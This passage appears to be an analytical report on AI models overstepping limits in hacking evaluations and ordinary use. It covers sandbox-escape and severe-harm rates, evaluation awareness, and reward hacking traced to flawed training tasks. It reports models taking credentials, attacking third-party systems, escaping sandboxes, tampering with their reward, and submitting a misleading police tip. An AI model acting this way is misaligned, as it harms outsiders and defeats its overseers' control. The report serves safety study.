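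In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed with the overall rating but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. It listed several kinds of clearly misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6, including a tendency to acquire API keys, which are credentials that let one program use another. Anthropic had told METR privately that this tendency had no clear source.

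METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own software tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. It thought other misaligned behaviour might remain undetected, some of it possibly more severe than the examples it knew about.

This was a good guess, since the January transcript was already in Anthropic's records. METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its Claude Code use instead of a tenth of it. That would probably have found more cases like the GitHub one, but not the January break-in, which happened in a separate evaluation harness.

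### Recreating the incidents

After the break-ins, Anthropic simulated such situations and tested eight released models in them, including the finished Opus 4.6. In each test, an AI model called an auditor wrote the instructions, made up the replies from machines and websites, and played any humans involved, so no real system was at risk.

One test was a capture-the-flag exercise, set on a realistic but fake internet, whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another test used ordinary programming and data work that a model could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. For this test, Anthropic counted concrete attempts to cross the boundary.

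| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasised that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, and they did in both tests. But in the hacking exercise, both newer models did severe harm more often than Opus 4.6. If Anthropic ran the exercise 150 times with each model, a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 would arise by chance about one time in twenty. However, a weaker model can also score well because it fails to find the harmful route.

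The improvement is clearer in the sandbox test. Opus 4.6 tried to cross the boundary almost as often as Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 never tried. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try, but its own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 was. The test involved no hacking exercise, so the willingness to cross a boundary was not specific to hacking.

A further simulation imitated parts of the attack in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face. Getting the flag required taking administrator credentials from an internal system and then attacking a fake Hugging Face. None of the eight models attacked the fake Hugging Face.

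### Why the rates are uncertain

Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour. At Harbour Lane, a player might report that the freight server is down and ask what to do. A fixed test could end there, but an auditor can rewind the conversation, have an invented manager write that the deadline is in an hour, and see how the player responds. If each attempt had a 10% chance of producing bad behaviour, three independent attempts would have a 27% chance of producing it at least once.

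In AISI's tests on the real internet, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in Anthropic's simulation was 82%, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and counting methods differed.

Another difficulty is that the models are right when they call the scene simulated. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model thought the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors. Attacking a fake company hurts nobody, so the behaviour is less alarming when the model guesses correctly. Anthropic still finds it concerning, because a model can't reliably tell a simulation from the real world.

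This also limits what we can learn about January from the hacking exercise. The exercise mostly measures whether a model will ignore a known limit on the assumption that nothing is real. The January model made a different mistake, since it had no stated scope to break and never called its surroundings simulated.

Mythos 5.1 got a perfect score in the simulated sandbox test, never showing this kind of behaviour, but Anthropic reported that an outside partner saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

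### Opus 4.6 in another model's place

Anthropic also restarted various released models from points in the transcripts of the other three break-ins. One of these points closely resembles the January incident: the internal research model had lost its target, had reached the internet and was about to move on to the machines next to that target. Restarted from there, the finished Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. The research model and Opus 5 almost never did.

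This suggests that the finished Opus 4.6 was more cautious than the January checkpoint, or that the checkpoint would often have held back too but happened not to. But Anthropic sampled only one turn from each restart, and a model that holds back for one turn may attack on the next. Opus 4.6 did worse when restarted from a later point, after the research model had been attacking for hundreds of actions and then recognised a real company. It backed off in none of those restarts, while Mythos 5.1, the best of the models tested, backed off in about 14%.

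The same model can therefore look careful or reckless depending on how far into an attack the test begins. The January model reached that stage of an attack through its own choices, which a test can't reproduce by restarting a model partway through a transcript it didn't produce.

### Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has since released a newer model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both names refer to the same underlying model, but the Fable version has stronger safeguards against misuse.

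Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model suspects that it is being tested. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, researchers ran automated audits and looked for signs in each model's internal activity, rather than in what it wrote, that it had recognised a test and let this affect a choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the LessWrong post that reports these figures, criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

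A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. In an alignment test, it may behave better because it thinks someone is judging it, but in a hacking exercise it may behave worse because it decides its targets are fake and thinks nobody will get hurt. The same uncertainty applies to Mythos 5.1, which never tried to cross the boundary in Anthropic's sandbox simulation but showed signs of suspecting a test in about a third of its audits.

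### Persistence outside hacking exercises

In September, Anthropic wrote that the misbehaviour in the four break-ins was unlikely to occur in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its 9 October report describes milder forms of the same persistence in other evaluations and in Anthropic's own daily use of Claude. In most of these cases, Claude could not finish the task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

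Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups: those in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits in its tool for opening web pages.

The cases involving a token or a fee are the most like the January case, because in each the model met a deliberate barrier and treated it as a technical problem. Anthropic says the known cases of running commands on someone else's server had minimal effects, although they may sound just as serious. It withheld many details, partly at the request of the organisations involved, so outsiders can't easily check this claim.

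Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields empty. This has little in common with using a stored password, except that in both cases the model acted on a real system without regard for the people who relied on it.

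Claude models also worked around barriers when their tasks had nothing to do with attacking anyone. Together with the GitHub token case, these cases make it harder to blame the January break-in entirely on the strange conditions of a hacking test, though those conditions probably made the behaviour much more severe.

### Training that rewards a way round

Anthropic has not found a definite cause. It mainly suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to earn its reward without doing the task as intended. Broken training tasks can accidentally reward this behaviour.

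In a hypothetical training task, a model must book a lorry on a copy of Harbour Lane's website. The booking button is broken, and the grading program checks only whether a booking exists at the end. In one attempt, the model reports the broken button and scores zero. In another, it finds a manager's password, logs in and writes the booking straight into the database, which earns full marks. Training reinforces the behaviour that earned the marks, so the model becomes a little more likely to look for passwords the next time a button fails.

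Similar behaviour appeared in the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic found that in flawed computer tasks where the intended solution was unavailable, the model tried guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other accounts' passwords and bypassing logins. It sometimes argued that this was acceptable because the website was simulated. Such behaviour appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. In a narrower group of interactive tasks, the rate late in training was about 0.09% for Opus 4.6 and 0.14% for Mythos 5.

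Flawed training tasks were fairly common. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking and broken setups. Opus 4.6 was released in February, so it was trained before this clean-up. Anthropic also admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

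To test whether such tasks can cause serious misbehaviour, Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on 80 of them. The variant attacked the fake Hugging Face in 38% of runs, compared with none for the released models. In other simulations it broke out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward. This is good evidence that rewarding workarounds can produce a model that attacks outsiders to finish a task. It is weaker evidence about what happened in January, because Anthropic chose all 80 tasks for their flaws, whereas normal training includes many sound tasks.

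Some evidence also counts against this explanation. Anthropic searched the training of several models for mild cases of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. If training had rewarded this, it should have become more common over time. In Opus 4.6 it stayed almost flat, at 2.9% of episodes early in training and 2.6% late. The search did not measure reckless actions that a model made no attempt to justify, which may be closer to what went wrong in January.

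### Training on impossible tasks

One proposed remedy is to make some training tasks impossible on purpose. Anthropic adds a legitimate obstacle to an ordinary task and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. In the lorry example, the website might state that only a manager can approve bookings this week. The model would earn full marks for reporting this and nothing for using the manager's password.

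Anthropic had early versions of a few such tasks when it trained Mythos 5, so Opus 4.6, an older model, probably had few or none. Anthropic was unsure of the tasks' quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, so it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now thinks this was a mistake and that the tasks were not particularly to blame for the laziness.

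A later experiment supports this view. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of alignment tasks. They then compared it with the released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same copy, in 12 simulated scenarios. On the ten-point scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the starting copy averaged about 5.2, the released model about 4.1, and the version with more alignment training about 2.8.

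The extra training therefore seems to have helped Mythos 5 reason more honestly about obstacles. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the impossible tasks, which were only one example of the alignment tasks Anthropic uses. It also measured reasoning in simulations, and less biased reasoning doesn't necessarily mean fewer break-ins.

It shows even less about Opus 4.6. Anthropic has not reported training a version of that model with more such tasks, and the January checkpoint had learned from a substantially different training mix. Biased reasoning also may not have been its main problem, because its failure to check whose machine it was using explains most of what it did.

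The January model also did part of what these tasks teach when it recognised that its exercise was impossible and tried to stop. In a normal training task, giving up ends the episode, so the model never has to decide what to do next. In January the session continued, and the model needed to keep leaving other people's systems alone for hundreds more actions. Training for that would require some tasks in which the quit command fails too and the model earns its reward by waiting.
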